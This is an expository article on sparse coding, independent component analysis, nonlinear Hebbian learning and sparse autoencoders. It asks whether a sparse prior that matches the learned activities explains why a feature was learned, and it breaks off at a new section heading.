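# Does matching a sparse prior explain why a feature was learned? Sparse coding, learning dynamics and the interpretation of learned dictionaries

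## What do sparse dictionary methods assume, and what is inferred when the result looks sparse?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of statistical methods that describe each item in a data set as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger, learned set called the *dictionary*. The items may be patches of photographs, snippets of sound or the internal activity of a neural network. Each dictionary element is a direction in the space of the data. In the 1990s, neuroscientists began using these methods to study why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. Since about 2023, researchers have used a closely related method, the sparse autoencoder, to look for understandable concepts inside language models.

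All these methods assume that each element is rarely active, so that for any one item most of the weights are zero or close to it. The weights usually do look like that after training, which may lead readers to conclude that the assumption was right and that it explains why the method learned these particular elements. Whether this follows depends on what the assumption is and where it enters the calculation.

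### The model and its prior

One equation underlies the whole family:

x = Wz + noise

Here x is one data item, written as a list of n numbers, such as the 256 brightness values of a 16 × 16 image patch. The dictionary W is a matrix with m columns, each of which is one dictionary direction. The list z holds m numbers, the *activities*, one per direction. The activities change from item to item, while W stays the same. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) sets out the model in this form for photographs. A *learned feature* is one column of W together with the pattern of its activity over the data.

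When m exceeds n, the dictionary is *overcomplete*, and the same item has many exact descriptions. For example, a dictionary for two-dimensional data might have three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, with activities 1, 1, 0. It is also 1.41 times the diagonal, with activities 0, 0, 1.41. Infinitely many weighted averages of these two descriptions also reconstruct the point exactly, so we cannot tell from reconstruction alone which description is correct.

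A prior is a probability distribution over activities that the researcher fixes in advance. A *sparse prior* has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so most activities are tiny and a few are large. Lewicki and Olshausen also assume that the activities of different features are statistically independent. This separate assumption is easy to overlook because the word "sparse" does not imply it.

The usual measure of heavy tails is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a variable after centring and scaling to unit variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian (the bell curve) and 6 for a Laplace distribution, which falls away exponentially on both sides of a pointed peak. Some authors subtract 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) do this in *Independent component analysis*, and warn that a few extreme observations can dominate an estimate of kurtosis.

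### How a prior becomes a penalty

Given an item x and a dictionary W, which activities are most probable? Bayes' rule gives the answer up to a constant:

p(z | x) ∝ p(x | z) · p(z)

If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the first factor is proportional to exp(−‖x − Wz‖² / 2σ²), where ‖x − Wz‖² is the squared reconstruction error. Let the prior have the form p(z) ∝ exp(−λ Σ S(zᵢ)), where S is some function that grows with the size of an activity and λ sets how steeply probability falls. Multiplying the two factors adds their exponents. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns the search for the most probable z into a minimisation:

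minimise ‖x − Wz‖² / 2σ² + λ Σ S(zᵢ)

The first term is a reconstruction loss and the second is the *sparsity penalty*. With a Laplace prior, S(z) is |z|, so the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute activities, known as the L1 penalty. In the two-dimensional example, the absolute activities sum to 2 for the description 1, 1, 0 and to 1.41 for 0, 0, 1.41, so the penalty is smaller for the diagonal alone. With a Gaussian prior, S(z) would be z², and the exact description with the smallest penalty would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.71, which uses all three directions.

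Multiplying the expression by 2σ² doesn't change the answer, but it gives the penalty a weight of 2σ²λ. A larger weight can therefore mean that we assume noisier data or smaller activities, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

Translating a penalty back into a prior is less reliable. One penalty in the early experiments on images was S(z) = −exp(−z²), which levels off for large activities. The corresponding "prior" also levels off, at a height above zero, so the area under it is infinite and it cannot be a probability distribution. A penalty can therefore work in training without representing a coherent belief about the data.

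### Inferring activities, then updating the dictionary

Learning alternates between two steps. In the inference step, the algorithm holds W fixed and solves the minimisation above for each item, usually by many small iterations. In the update step, it holds the activities fixed and changes W to reduce the remaining error, e = x − Wz. The change in W is proportional to the average of e times zᵀ. Each column therefore moves towards the error in proportion to its activity, and a column with zero activity on an item does not change in response to that item.

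The penalty influences the dictionary only through the inferred activities, because the dictionary update contains no penalty term. This is one reason the prior's effect on the learned features is hard to determine from the objective.

Doubling a column and halving its activity leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so without a further constraint the columns would grow and the activities would shrink towards zero. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) handled this by adjusting the length of each column during training so that all activities kept the same variance. Lewicki and Olshausen later showed that the adjustment was needed because the 1996 algorithm uses only the most probable activities for each item, while a full likelihood calculation averages over all plausible ones. Since the algorithm sets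 the variance of the activities directly, a match between that variance and the prior's is not evidence for the prior.

### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for directions along which the data's projections are as non-Gaussian, or as independent of one another, as possible. In its basic form, it is the same model with as many features as inputs and no noise. W then has an inverse, and the activities are z = W⁻¹x. Every invertible W reconstructs the data perfectly, so ICA chooses W entirely by the statistics of z.

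Hyvärinen and Oja introduce independent component analysis with two microphones that record two people talking at once. Each recording is a different weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. This is possible if the voices are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. For example, an equal mixture of two independent Laplace variables has a kurtosis of 4.5, against 6 for either one alone, so the direction with the highest kurtosis isolates a single source. If both sources are Gaussian, every mixture has a kurtosis of 3, and the right direction can't be identified from the data. The dictionary then lacks *identifiability*, meaning that two dictionaries can differ by more than order and scale and both be consistent with the data and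 the assumptions.

Practitioners usually begin with *whitening*, a linear transformation that leaves the data uncorrelated and with equal variance in every direction. W must then be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For 16 × 16 patches, this reduces the number of free parameters from 65,536 to 32,640. With a sparse prior, ICA on whitened data searches for the rotation with the lowest average sparsity penalty. This is closely related to sparse coding, and Olshausen (1996), in *Learning linear, sparse, factorial codes*, showed a formal relationship between the 1996 image algorithm and an ICA algorithm that Bell and Sejnowski had published a year earlier.

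### What the method found in natural images

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to light and dark in a small region (they are *localised*), to edges at a particular angle (*oriented*) and to detail at a particular scale (*bandpass*). Earlier learning algorithms had failed to produce a full set of filters with all three properties. Principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that stretch across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field noted that these patterns look the same when the images' phases are scrambled, which removes all edges. Pairwise correlations between pixels therefore could not explain why the cortical filters are localised.

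For their own experiment, they used ten 512 × 512-pixel photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, filtered to flatten the spectrum and remove the finest detail. They trained 192 dictionary directions on 16 × 16 patches, starting from random values. The penalty was log(1 + z²), which corresponds to a Cauchy prior. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates and 400,000 patches. The vast majority of its directions were localised, oriented and selective for scale. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with roughly 1.5 octaves and 2 for simple cells.

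The activities were also sparser than before training. At a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance, their kurtosis rose from 7.0 with the random starting dictionary to 20 with the learned one, and their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The kurtosis of 7.0 shows that the activities were already heavy-tailed before the dictionary had learned anything, which Olshausen and Field attributed to the sparsifying step of inference.

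They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions (short waves under a bell-shaped envelope). These images have *true components*, the directions used to generate the data. The algorithm recovered them, even though the shape of its penalty did not match the distribution behind the pixel and grating images. The three penalties they tried on natural images also gave qualitatively similar results.

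Olshausen and Field's follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), considered codes with more features than effective input dimensions. Inference in these codes uses only the directions needed to represent an image. A unit's response therefore depends on its competitors as well as its own filter, so it is no longer a purely linear function of the image. This may explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells. Lewicki and Olshausen also learned dictionaries from 12 × 12 patches, using a Laplace prior. Nearly all the directions looked like Gabor functions, both in a complete dictionary and in one twice that size.

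The resemblance to the cortex has limits. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* recounts that Ringach found important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques. Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together *sufficient* to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This is a *normative explanation*, which accounts for a feature by showing that it is optimal for some assumed goal. A more basic limit is that sufficiency does not rule out the possibility that other goals would have produced the same filters.

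### Why the method moved to language models

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, would like to understand a language model one neuron at a time, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

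*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Each network is trained to compress a list of feature values into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, and then reconstruct the list using a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features are active most of the time, the trained network in one example represents only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When the features are rarely active, it fits more of them into the same space, along directions that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes as nearly orthogonal.

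If two features share a dimension and each is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only one input in 10,000. When only one is active, it still slightly changes the value read for the other. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the nonlinearity suppresses this small interference but also shrinks the values that should be kept.

If language models work this way, their activations are sums of a few directions from an overcomplete dictionary, as the sparse coding model describes. But the experimenters chose how rare the features were in the toy networks, so the result shows what a network does with sparse features. Other evidence is needed to show that large language models have sparse features.

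### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) applies the model to the activations of another network. Classical sparse coding solves a separate minimisation for every item, which, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, does not scale to modern language models. An SAE replaces the minimisation with a trained encoder that predicts the activities in one pass. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the two common versions. In the first, the encoder multiplies the activation vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

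z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|, the same reconstruction loss and L1 penalty as before. The decoder matrix W_dec is the dictionary, and each entry of z is a *latent*, one hidden unit of the SAE. Since the ReLU rules out negative activities, the corresponding prior is the positive half of a Laplace distribution. The second version, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the K largest entries of z for each item and sets the rest to zero.

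These changes affect what we can infer from sparse activity. With TopK, at most K latents can be active per item because the researcher has set that limit. In either version, the encoder is a restricted function, close to linear, so it may miss the best sparse description even when one exists. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this shortfall the amortisation gap. The activities of an SAE are therefore not, in general, the most probable ones under its own prior.

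SAE activations can be extremely sparse. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b in *The Geometry of Concepts*. On average, 41 latents were active at a time, about a quarter of one percent. Many SAE latents also have short descriptions. Peng and colleagues mention early examples such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

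### Three meanings of "sparse" and four claims

The word "sparse" has three different uses in this literature, and slides between them do much of the work in the tempting conclusion.

"Sparse" can describe an assumption about activity, the prior or penalty, which a researcher can write down before collecting any data.

Sparsity can describe the data. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that any given image can be described with a few descriptors from a large set. Li and colleagues list the corresponding conjecture for language models among the assumptions that motivate SAEs. It holds that a network computes many features, represents each as a direction, adds the directions together, and uses only a few at once. Both conjectures are about the images or networks themselves, so they could be false no matter how an algorithm behaves.

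"Sparse" can also describe the resulting code, as measured by a histogram of activities or a count of active latents. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) warn that a brain area with sparse activity need not implement a sparse-coding scheme. They add that activity in the primary visual cortex may be less sparse than researchers once thought, even though sparse coding of natural images yields filters like those found there.

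The inference under examination runs from the third meaning back to the other two. A method assumed a sparse prior, the activity of its features turned out sparse, and so the prior was correct and explains why the method learned those features. A related step appears in Li and colleagues, who observe that SAE latents fire in more consistent contexts than neurons do and suggest that SAEs "may be learning the true latents underlying the network's computation". They hedge it, and their premise is interpretability rather than sparseness, but the destination is the same. Four separate claims sit inside the inference:

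1. *The activity fits the prior.* This concerns only the shape of a histogram, and it can hold when the other three claims fail, because inference pushes activity towards zero even with a random dictionary.

2. *A different prior would have given different features.* This can fail while the activity fits well, as it apparently did when three different penalties gave Olshausen and Field much the same filters.

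3. *Training selected the feature for its sparseness.* This can hold although a change of prior makes no difference, since many priors share a preference for heavy tails; and it can fail for a feature with very sparse activity, if the starting weights or the reconstruction loss put the feature there.

4. *The feature is a true component.* This can hold under a prior of the wrong shape, as in the artificial images, and it can fail when the other three hold, because ICA still returns the most non-Gaussian directions, as Hyvärinen and Oja note, when the data contain no independent components to find.

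## How does a learning rule select a feature?

In sparse coding, the prior affects the dictionary only through the inferred activities. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (Brito and Gerstner, 2016) derives the resulting learning rule for a dictionary with a single direction. The rule is short, and many other models of feature learning share it, including some without a prior.

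### From the loss to a Hebbian rule

Consider one unit with a weight vector w of length 1 and an activity z that cannot be negative. Its loss on an item x is

½‖x − wz‖² + λS(z)

which is the sparse coding loss with the noise variance absorbed into λ. The inference step holds w fixed and finds the z with the lowest loss. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

z + λS′(z) = w·x

where S′ is the slope of the penalty and w·x is the *projection* of the item onto w, the sum of the inputs weighted by the entries of w. The activity depends on the item only through this one number. We can write it as z = g(w·x), where g is the inverse of the function z + λS′(z). The penalty fixes the shape of g and has no other influence on learning.

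The L1 penalty has a slope of 1, so z is w·x − λ when this is positive and zero otherwise. With λ = 3, a projection of 2 produces no activity and a projection of 5 produces an activity of 2. The L0 penalty, which is the same for any non-zero activity, leaves projections above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The Cauchy penalty, log(1 + z²), has no sharp threshold. With λ = 3, it shrinks small positive projections to about a seventh of their size and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

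The update step then changes w in proportion to the remaining error times the activity, which is (x − wz)z, or xz − wz². The second term points along w itself, so it changes only the length of w, and the algorithm resets that length to 1 after every step. What remains is

Δw ∝ x g(w·x)

This is a *Hebbian* rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection grows stronger when the cells it joins are active together. The rule is nonlinear because g is nonlinear. With a linear g, it would find the direction of greatest variance, which is the first principal component.

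### What the rule climbs

The next step holds for any function f in the place of g. Let F be the integral of f from zero, so that f is the slope of F. The derivative of F(w·x) with respect to w is x f(w·x), which is exactly the Hebbian change. Each update is therefore a small step uphill on F for one item. Over many items the rule climbs the average

⟨F(w·x)⟩

among weight vectors of length 1. It is convenient to call this average the *score* of the direction w. Statisticians know the search for high-scoring directions as *projection pursuit*, a technique for finding revealing one-dimensional views of data with many dimensions. As Hyvärinen and Oja point out in their review of 2000, projection pursuit assumes no model of how the data arose, and in particular no independent components.

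For sparse coding with one unit, substituting the best z into the loss gives ½‖x‖² − F(w·x), provided that the penalty is zero when the activity is zero. The first term doesn't depend on w, so minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the score, and choosing a prior means choosing F.

A small example shows how F can score one direction above another. Suppose the data are white, so that projections onto every direction have unit variance. The projections follow a Laplace distribution along one direction and a Gaussian along another. With the L1 penalty, F is half the squared amount by which a projection exceeds λ. For λ = 3, the Laplace projection exceeds the threshold on 0.7% of items and the Gaussian on 0.13%, and the Laplace excesses are also larger, so the Laplace direction scores about 35 times higher. Lowering λ to 1 changes the prior a great deal and reduces this ratio to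 1.6, but the Laplace direction still has the higher score and is still selected.

### The same rule without a prior

Brito and Gerstner write f as f(u) = h(g(u)). The response curve g gives a neuron's firing rate for a given input, and the plasticity function h gives the change in a synapse for a given firing rate. An experimenter could measure the two separately in a neuron. In sparse coding, g is nonlinear and h is linear, while typical ICA algorithms have the reverse. Both can produce the same learning rule, because only f appears in it.

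They then computed f for a model of real neurons. They modeled the response with a spiking neuron whose parameters were fitted to pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. This neuron is silent below an input current of 0.08 nanoamperes, and above that its firing rate rises roughly linearly. They modeled the plasticity with a rule fitted to measurements in visual cortex, in which firing below about 22 spikes per second weakens a synapse and faster firing strengthens it. The combined f is zero up to 0.08 nanoamperes, negative up to 0.23 and positive above that. Brito and Gerstner call this shape a quadratic rectifier. An older theory of plasticity by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro also reduces to a rule of this form, with a threshold that follows the neuron's recent activity.

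Neither of these models contains a distribution that specifies how often a feature should be active. If they learn the same features as sparse coding, we cannot infer from the features alone that a sparse prior produced them.

### Ten nonlinearities on natural images

To test how much the choice of f matters, Brito and Gerstner took a million 16 × 16-pixel patches from the photographs that Olshausen and Field used. They whitened the patches fully and rotated some of them by 90 degrees to avoid a bias towards particular orientations. Their main comparison covered five nonlinearities: the quadratic rectifier, the functions g for the L1, L0 and Cauchy penalties, and the "negative sigmoid" −tanh(u) from an ICA algorithm.

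Their first test involved no learning. They chose five candidate filters: random weights, a coarse and a fine wave pattern that each cover the whole patch, a round spot with a surround, and a localised, oriented Gabor function. They then scored each filter under each of the five nonlinearities. The Gabor function had the highest score under all five, and the filters' relative scores were very similar across nonlinearities.

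Five hand-picked candidates leave most of a 256-dimensional space untested, so in the second test Brito and Gerstner let single units learn from random starting weights, four times for each function. They added five more functions and also ran all ten with the sign reversed.

| f(u) | Where it comes from | Learned filter | Filter with −f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rectifier, thresholds 1 and 2 | Models of cortical plasticity | Localised, oriented | Random pattern |
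| Linear rectifier, threshold 3 | L1 sparse coding | Localised, oriented | Random pattern |
| Smooth threshold, λ = 3 | Cauchy sparse coding | Localised, oriented | Random pattern |
| Hard threshold at 3 | L0 sparse coding | Localised, oriented | Random pattern |
| −tanh(u) | ICA | Localised, oriented | Random pattern |
| u³ | Kurtosis | Localised, oriented | Random pattern |
| −sin(u) | Arbitrary | Localised, oriented | Random pattern |
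| u | Linear learning | No selectivity | No selectivity |
| \|u\| − 2 where positive, otherwise 0 | Arbitrary, symmetric | Localised, not oriented | Not oriented |
| −cos(u) | Arbitrary, symmetric | Localised, not oriented | Not oriented |

The sine function is the most informative entry in the table. It gave the same kind of filter as L1 sparse coding, even though it is not a plausible model of a neuron and nobody proposed it as a prior for images.

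The exceptions follow from the definition of the score. When f(u) = u, F is half the squared projection, so the score is half the variance. Whitening has made the variance equal in every direction, so every direction has the same score. When f is symmetric, so that f(u) = f(−u), F takes opposite values for u and −u. If the data contain every patch as often as its negative, these values cancel and every direction scores zero. Natural images are not perfectly symmetric in this way, and the small remaining asymmetry was apparently enough to produce localised filters but not oriented ones.

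### Which nonlinearities work

Filters that resemble edges have heavier-tailed projections on natural images than other filters do. Brito and Gerstner used this to predict, without any image data, whether a given f would work. Their *selectivity index* compares the average of F for a Laplace variable l, which stands in for an edge filter, with its average for a Gaussian variable n, both with unit variance:

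SI = (⟨F(l)⟩ − ⟨F(n)⟩) / σ_F

The denominator is the geometric mean of the root-mean-square values of F under the two distributions, so multiplying f by a positive constant does not change the index. For f(u) = u³, F is u⁴/4, and the numerator is a quarter of the difference between the two kurtoses, (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75. Dividing by the denominator, 5.67, gives an index of 0.13. A positive index means that the rule should move towards heavy tails.

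The index also shows which parameter values work for a family of functions. A linear rectifier needs a threshold above zero. At a threshold of exactly zero, the average of its F is a quarter of the variance for any symmetric variable, so, like the linear function, it cannot distinguish between symmetric variables with the same variance. If the quadratic rectifier's lower threshold is 1, its upper threshold must be below about 3.5. A power function of the positive part of u works for any exponent above 1. The Cauchy function has a small positive index for every λ above zero. A rising sigmoid centred on zero has a negative index.

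Reversing the sign of f reverses the sign of F and therefore of the index. Any function with a non-zero index works either as it is or with its sign reversed, and in this sense half of all functions are suitable. The other half lead a unit to the directions with the lightest tails, which in natural images are patterns without structure. Brito and Gerstner conclude that a unit trained on whitened natural images will generally learn either a localised edge detector or a random pattern spread over the patch.

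The index reduces a whole data set to two textbook distributions, so it can predict which way a learning rule will climb but not what the final filter will look like, which depends on the photographs.

### Why a wrong source density can find the right directions

A mathematical result from ICA underlies this robustness. *Independent component analysis by general nonlinear Hebbian-like learning rules* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1998) shows that when whitened data really are mixtures of independent sources, the same Hebbian rule can recover a source with practically any nonlinear f, as long as the rule has the right sign for that source's distribution.

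The proof looks at what happens to the score when the weight vector turns slightly away from a source. Let s₁ and s₂ be two independent sources with mean zero and unit variance. Because the data are white, the true directions of the sources are perpendicular. If w points along the first source, the projection is s₁. If w turns by a small angle ε towards the second, the projection becomes s₁ cos ε + s₂ sin ε, which is approximately s₁ + εs₂ − ½ε²s₁. Expanding F around s₁ to second order in ε gives

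score(ε) ≈ E[F(s₁)] + ε E[s₂ f(s₁)] − ½ε² E[s₁ f(s₁)] + ½ε² E[s₂² f′(s₁)]

where E denotes the average. Independence lets us split the averages of products. The term in ε is zero, because s₂ has mean zero. In the last term, s₂² averages to 1, which leaves E[f′(s₁)]. The score therefore changes by

−½ε² (E[s₁ f(s₁)] − E[f′(s₁)])

The true direction is a stable maximum when turning away from it lowers the score, and this is the case when

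E[s f(s)] > E[f′(s)]

If the inequality is reversed, the true direction is a minimum, and replacing f with −f makes it a maximum. Rotating towards any other source gives the same result, since the properties of s₂ drop out of the calculation.

For f(u) = u³, the left side is the average of s⁴, and the right side is 3 times the average of s², which comes to 3 because s² averages 1. The difference between the two sides is therefore the kurtosis minus 3, which is 3 for a Laplace source, 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform one. The next table adds a second nonlinearity and a source that is exactly zero on 90% of items and Gaussian on the rest.

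| Source with unit variance | Difference for f(u) = u³ | Difference for f(u) = −tanh(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3 | 0.15 |
| Zero on 90% of items, otherwise Gaussian | 27 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.13 |

The numbers in the two columns differ widely, but their signs agree. The Gaussian gives zero in both columns because the two averages are equal for every smooth f when the variable is Gaussian with unit variance. This is another way to see why ICA cannot recover Gaussian sources.

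This explains how a wrong prior can lead to the right dictionary. When ICA maximises the probability of whitened data, the assumed density of a source enters only through its logarithm, F. Using −tanh corresponds to assuming a density proportional to 1/cosh(u), a smooth bump with exponential tails. This density is badly wrong for a source that is exactly zero on most items, because it gives no special weight to zero. The entry of 0.68 is still positive, however, so the source's true direction is a stable maximum. An error in the assumed density affects stability only if it changes the sign of this entry.

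Hyvärinen and Oja note in their review that an analyst needs to know only whether a source has heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian, but that a mistake about this gives "completely wrong results". For example, if the rule's sign is chosen for Laplace sources, a uniform source is a minimum, and the rule moves away from it. Rattray and Basalyga point out in *Scaling laws and local minima in Hebbian ICA* that, with the right sign, one nonlinearity can extract sources of both types, although it may need a great many examples.

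The condition is local, so by itself it doesn't exclude other maxima that correspond to no source. *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component Analysis* gives a stronger result for f(u) = u³. The excess kurtosis of a mixture is the sum of the sources' excess kurtoses, each multiplied by the fourth power of that source's weight. Since the squared weights must add up to 1, spreading weight over several sources lowers the total, as in the earlier example of two mixed Laplace variables. If at least one source has heavy tails, the maxima lie exactly at single heavy-tailed sources.

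The choice of f still affects the quality of the estimate. With f(u) = u³, an item with a projection of 10 adds 10,000 times as much to the score as an item with a projection of 1, so a few outliers can move the learned direction. With f(u) = −tanh(u), the ratio is about 21. The 1998 paper recommends choosing f for statistical reasons, such as robustness to outliers, or for ease of computation.

The result also suggests why Olshausen and Field's algorithm recovered the single pixels and gratings behind their artificial images even though its penalty had the wrong shape. It does not cover natural images, which are not sums of independent sources. Brito and Gerstner stress that earlier work had shown the robustness on unmixing problems, which did not guarantee that it would hold for real data. Their simulations provide empirical evidence, but not a proof, that it extends to natural images.

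### From one unit to a thousand

A single unit finds one high-scoring direction. In a dictionary with many, each unit also needs a reason not to learn the same one. Applying the inference step to unit j of a larger dictionary gives

zⱼ = g(wⱼ·x − Σ (wⱼ·wₖ)zₖ)

where the sum runs over all other units k. A unit that overlaps with an active neighbour receives inhibition from it, in proportion to the overlap. The expression inside g is the projection of wⱼ onto an *effective input*,

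x̃ⱼ = x − Σ wₖzₖ

which is the part of the item that the other units have not reconstructed. The weights then follow Δwⱼ ∝ x̃ⱼ g(wⱼ·x̃ⱼ). Each unit thus carries out projection pursuit on what its competitors leave over, and because they are learning too, this remainder changes during training.

For the simulations, Brito and Gerstner changed this scheme in two ways that suit real neurons better. They let the inhibitory connections learn from correlated activity, which made the units' responses uncorrelated, and they updated the weights with the full input x instead of the effective input. They concede that the second change has no theoretical justification, but report that it did not qualitatively change the filters.

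The filters in networks of 50 units varied in position, orientation and shape, and with 1,000 units they varied more. To see whether the single-unit theory could predict this, Brito and Gerstner computed the score of Gabor functions over a range of lengths, widths and frequencies. Most learned filters had values close to those with the highest score, which occurred at a width of about 3 to 4 pixels. For all five nonlinearities, the score was the same at all positions except near the border of the patch, and it was higher for horizontal and vertical orientations. Single units accordingly learned mostly horizontal or vertical filters at random positions. In the network of 50, competition pushed some units to other angles, and the network of 1,000 covered the full range of angles.

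The nonlinearities did affect the filters. The L0 function, for example, produced shorter filters than the rectifiers. But any one model's filters changed more between 50 and 1,000 units than filters differed between models of the same size. A researcher who compared filter shapes with cortical recordings to decide between two priors could therefore mistake an effect of network size for a difference between the priors.

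The single-unit runs also show that localised, oriented filters can be learned without an overcomplete dictionary, although Olshausen and Field had argued that sparse coding needs one to produce them. The learning also didn't require a population in which few units are active at once. People call both low activity across a population and heavy tails in one unit's responses "sparse", but they are different properties, and only the heavy tails were necessary here.

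### Speech, secondary visual cortex and misaligned eyes

If the input statistics determine the features, different inputs should produce different features, and these should again hardly depend on f. Brito and Gerstner tried three more data sets, all whitened.

The first consisted of recordings of one American speaker, cut into 400-millisecond segments with 20 frequency bands from 0.2 to 4 kilohertz. The learned filter responded to a limited range of frequencies during a short interval, as auditory neurons do.

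For the secondary visual cortex (V2), the input was the responses to natural images of 512 model cells of the primary visual cortex, arranged in an 8 × 8 grid with eight orientations at each point. The learned filter combined cells with the same preferred orientation at neighbouring positions.

The last data set imitated strabismus, a condition in which the two eyes point in different directions. Each item joined two unrelated image patches, one per eye. The unit learned an edge filter for only one eye, which agrees with experiments on animals. It had learned a filter for both eyes when their images matched.

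In all three cases, the projections onto the learned filter had longer tails than those onto a random filter or a comparison pattern, and all five nonlinearities gave the learned filter the highest score. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for image patches because the filters were learned with only one nonlinearity, the quadratic rectifier, and the other four were used only to compare them with two alternatives. Brito and Gerstner acknowledge that a systematic search like the one they did with Gabor functions may not be possible for such data.

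### Were the features learned because they match the prior?

Sparse coding assumes a prior distribution over activities, so if the model is right, the activities after training should follow that prior. Brito and Gerstner argue that such a match could not explain the features, because learning led to much the same features under quite different priors and so would have led to them without a match. They add that the activities generally do not match the assumed prior anyway. A researcher could look for a prior that does match, but this would not change the predicted features.

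The argument is persuasive because it rests on an intervention. Replacing the Cauchy penalty with L1, or with a sine function, shows what happens under another prior, which we can't learn from observing that a filter's activity fits a Cauchy distribution. The experiment tests the second of the four claims, that a different prior would have given different features, and the claim largely fails for this family of priors.

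The same experiment supports part of the third claim, that training selected the feature for its sparseness. Reversing the sign of f is also an intervention, and it replaced edge filters with random patterns. Edge filters appear instead of random patterns because their projections have heavy tails, and the rule moves the weights towards such projections. Brito and Gerstner write that "kurtotic prior assumptions enable feature learning", while the specific prior matters less than one might expect. A sparse prior therefore explains part of why the feature was learned, but only through a property that it shares with half of all functions.

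Brito and Gerstner's argument weakens the case for preferring one theory over another more than it weakens the idea that learning optimises something. Sparse coding, ICA and several models of synaptic plasticity have different goals but produce the same filters, so the filters can't show which goal is right. For the same reason, they give more weight to the algorithm than to the formal statistical model. The models assume that features are independent, but in natural images they are not, and once an assumption fails, the theory no longer guarantees what the algorithm will find.

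The word "largely" needs some qualification. The comparison rests mostly on whether filters look localised and oriented, and the difference between L0 and L1 may matter to someone interested in the filters' exact length. Each penalty also acts on one unit's activity at a time. A prior can also describe how units depend on one another, and some models with such priors learn different features.

### What the data must provide

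The simulations used whitened patches, and the result depends more on the whitening than on the choice of the nonlinearity f. Brito and Gerstner repeated them with the filter that Olshausen and Field had applied to the same photographs. That filter assumes an idealised spectrum and leaves the input slightly non-white, with some extra variance at coarse scales. Small networks then learned patterns that extended over most of the patch, much like principal components. Competition pushed some of the patterns towards small, localised shapes only in the network of 1,000 units.

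A Gaussian projection can score higher than a heavier-tailed Laplace projection if its standard deviation is only 20% larger. With f(u) = u³, the score is a quarter of the average fourth power. This average is 6 for a Laplace projection with unit variance and 3 × 1.2⁴, or about 6.2, for a Gaussian projection with a standard deviation of 1.2.

de Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, ran into this problem in a simulation and found a way around it. One group of 20 inputs shared a sparse signal, and another group of 20 shared a Gaussian signal with a standard deviation 1.2 times as large. A nonlinear Hebbian rule with a decay term that stabilises the weights learned the Gaussian signal. The rule that succeeded has a different second term:

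Δw ∝ xz² − ⟨z²⟩xz

The first term is Hebbian growth with f(u) = u² for positive projections. The second weakens synapses in proportion to input times activity, at a rate set by the recent average of z². The second term cancels the effect of variance, because the rule increases the average of (z/σ)³, where σ is the root-mean-square activity, and rescaling a direction does not change this quantity. A unit with this rule learned localised filters from unwhitened images, so only some learning rules need whitened data.

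Even after whitening, projection pursuit cannot select a direction if all directions have equally heavy tails. Suppose that each item is a patch of white Gaussian noise multiplied by a random contrast, low for most patches and high for a few. Every projection of such data has the same heavy-tailed distribution, so any weight vector produces sparse-looking responses, and all directions have the same score under any f. Such data have an *elliptical* distribution, one whose contours of equal probability are ellipsoids.

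Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, found that elliptical data also fail to produce localised weights under a quite different kind of learning. They trained networks to tell signals with short-range correlations from signals with long-range ones, without penalising activity or requiring independence. For a single ReLU unit, they derived an equation for the early stage of training. One of its terms depends on the covariance of the inputs and limits the size of the weights, while the other depends on the full distribution of individual input values and determines whether the weights become localised. Inputs restricted to the values +1 and −1 favoured localisation most strongly, even though their kurtosis of 1 is the lowest possible. Gaussian inputs produced no localisation, and neither did elliptical inputs with a kurtosis far above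 3. These kurtosis values describe the inputs, not the unit's responses, so they do not contradict the results on image patches. The findings show that a localised filter can arise without any pressure towards sparse activity, and that heavy tails in the data do not guarantee one.

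## When does the choice of prior change the features, and does it then explain them?

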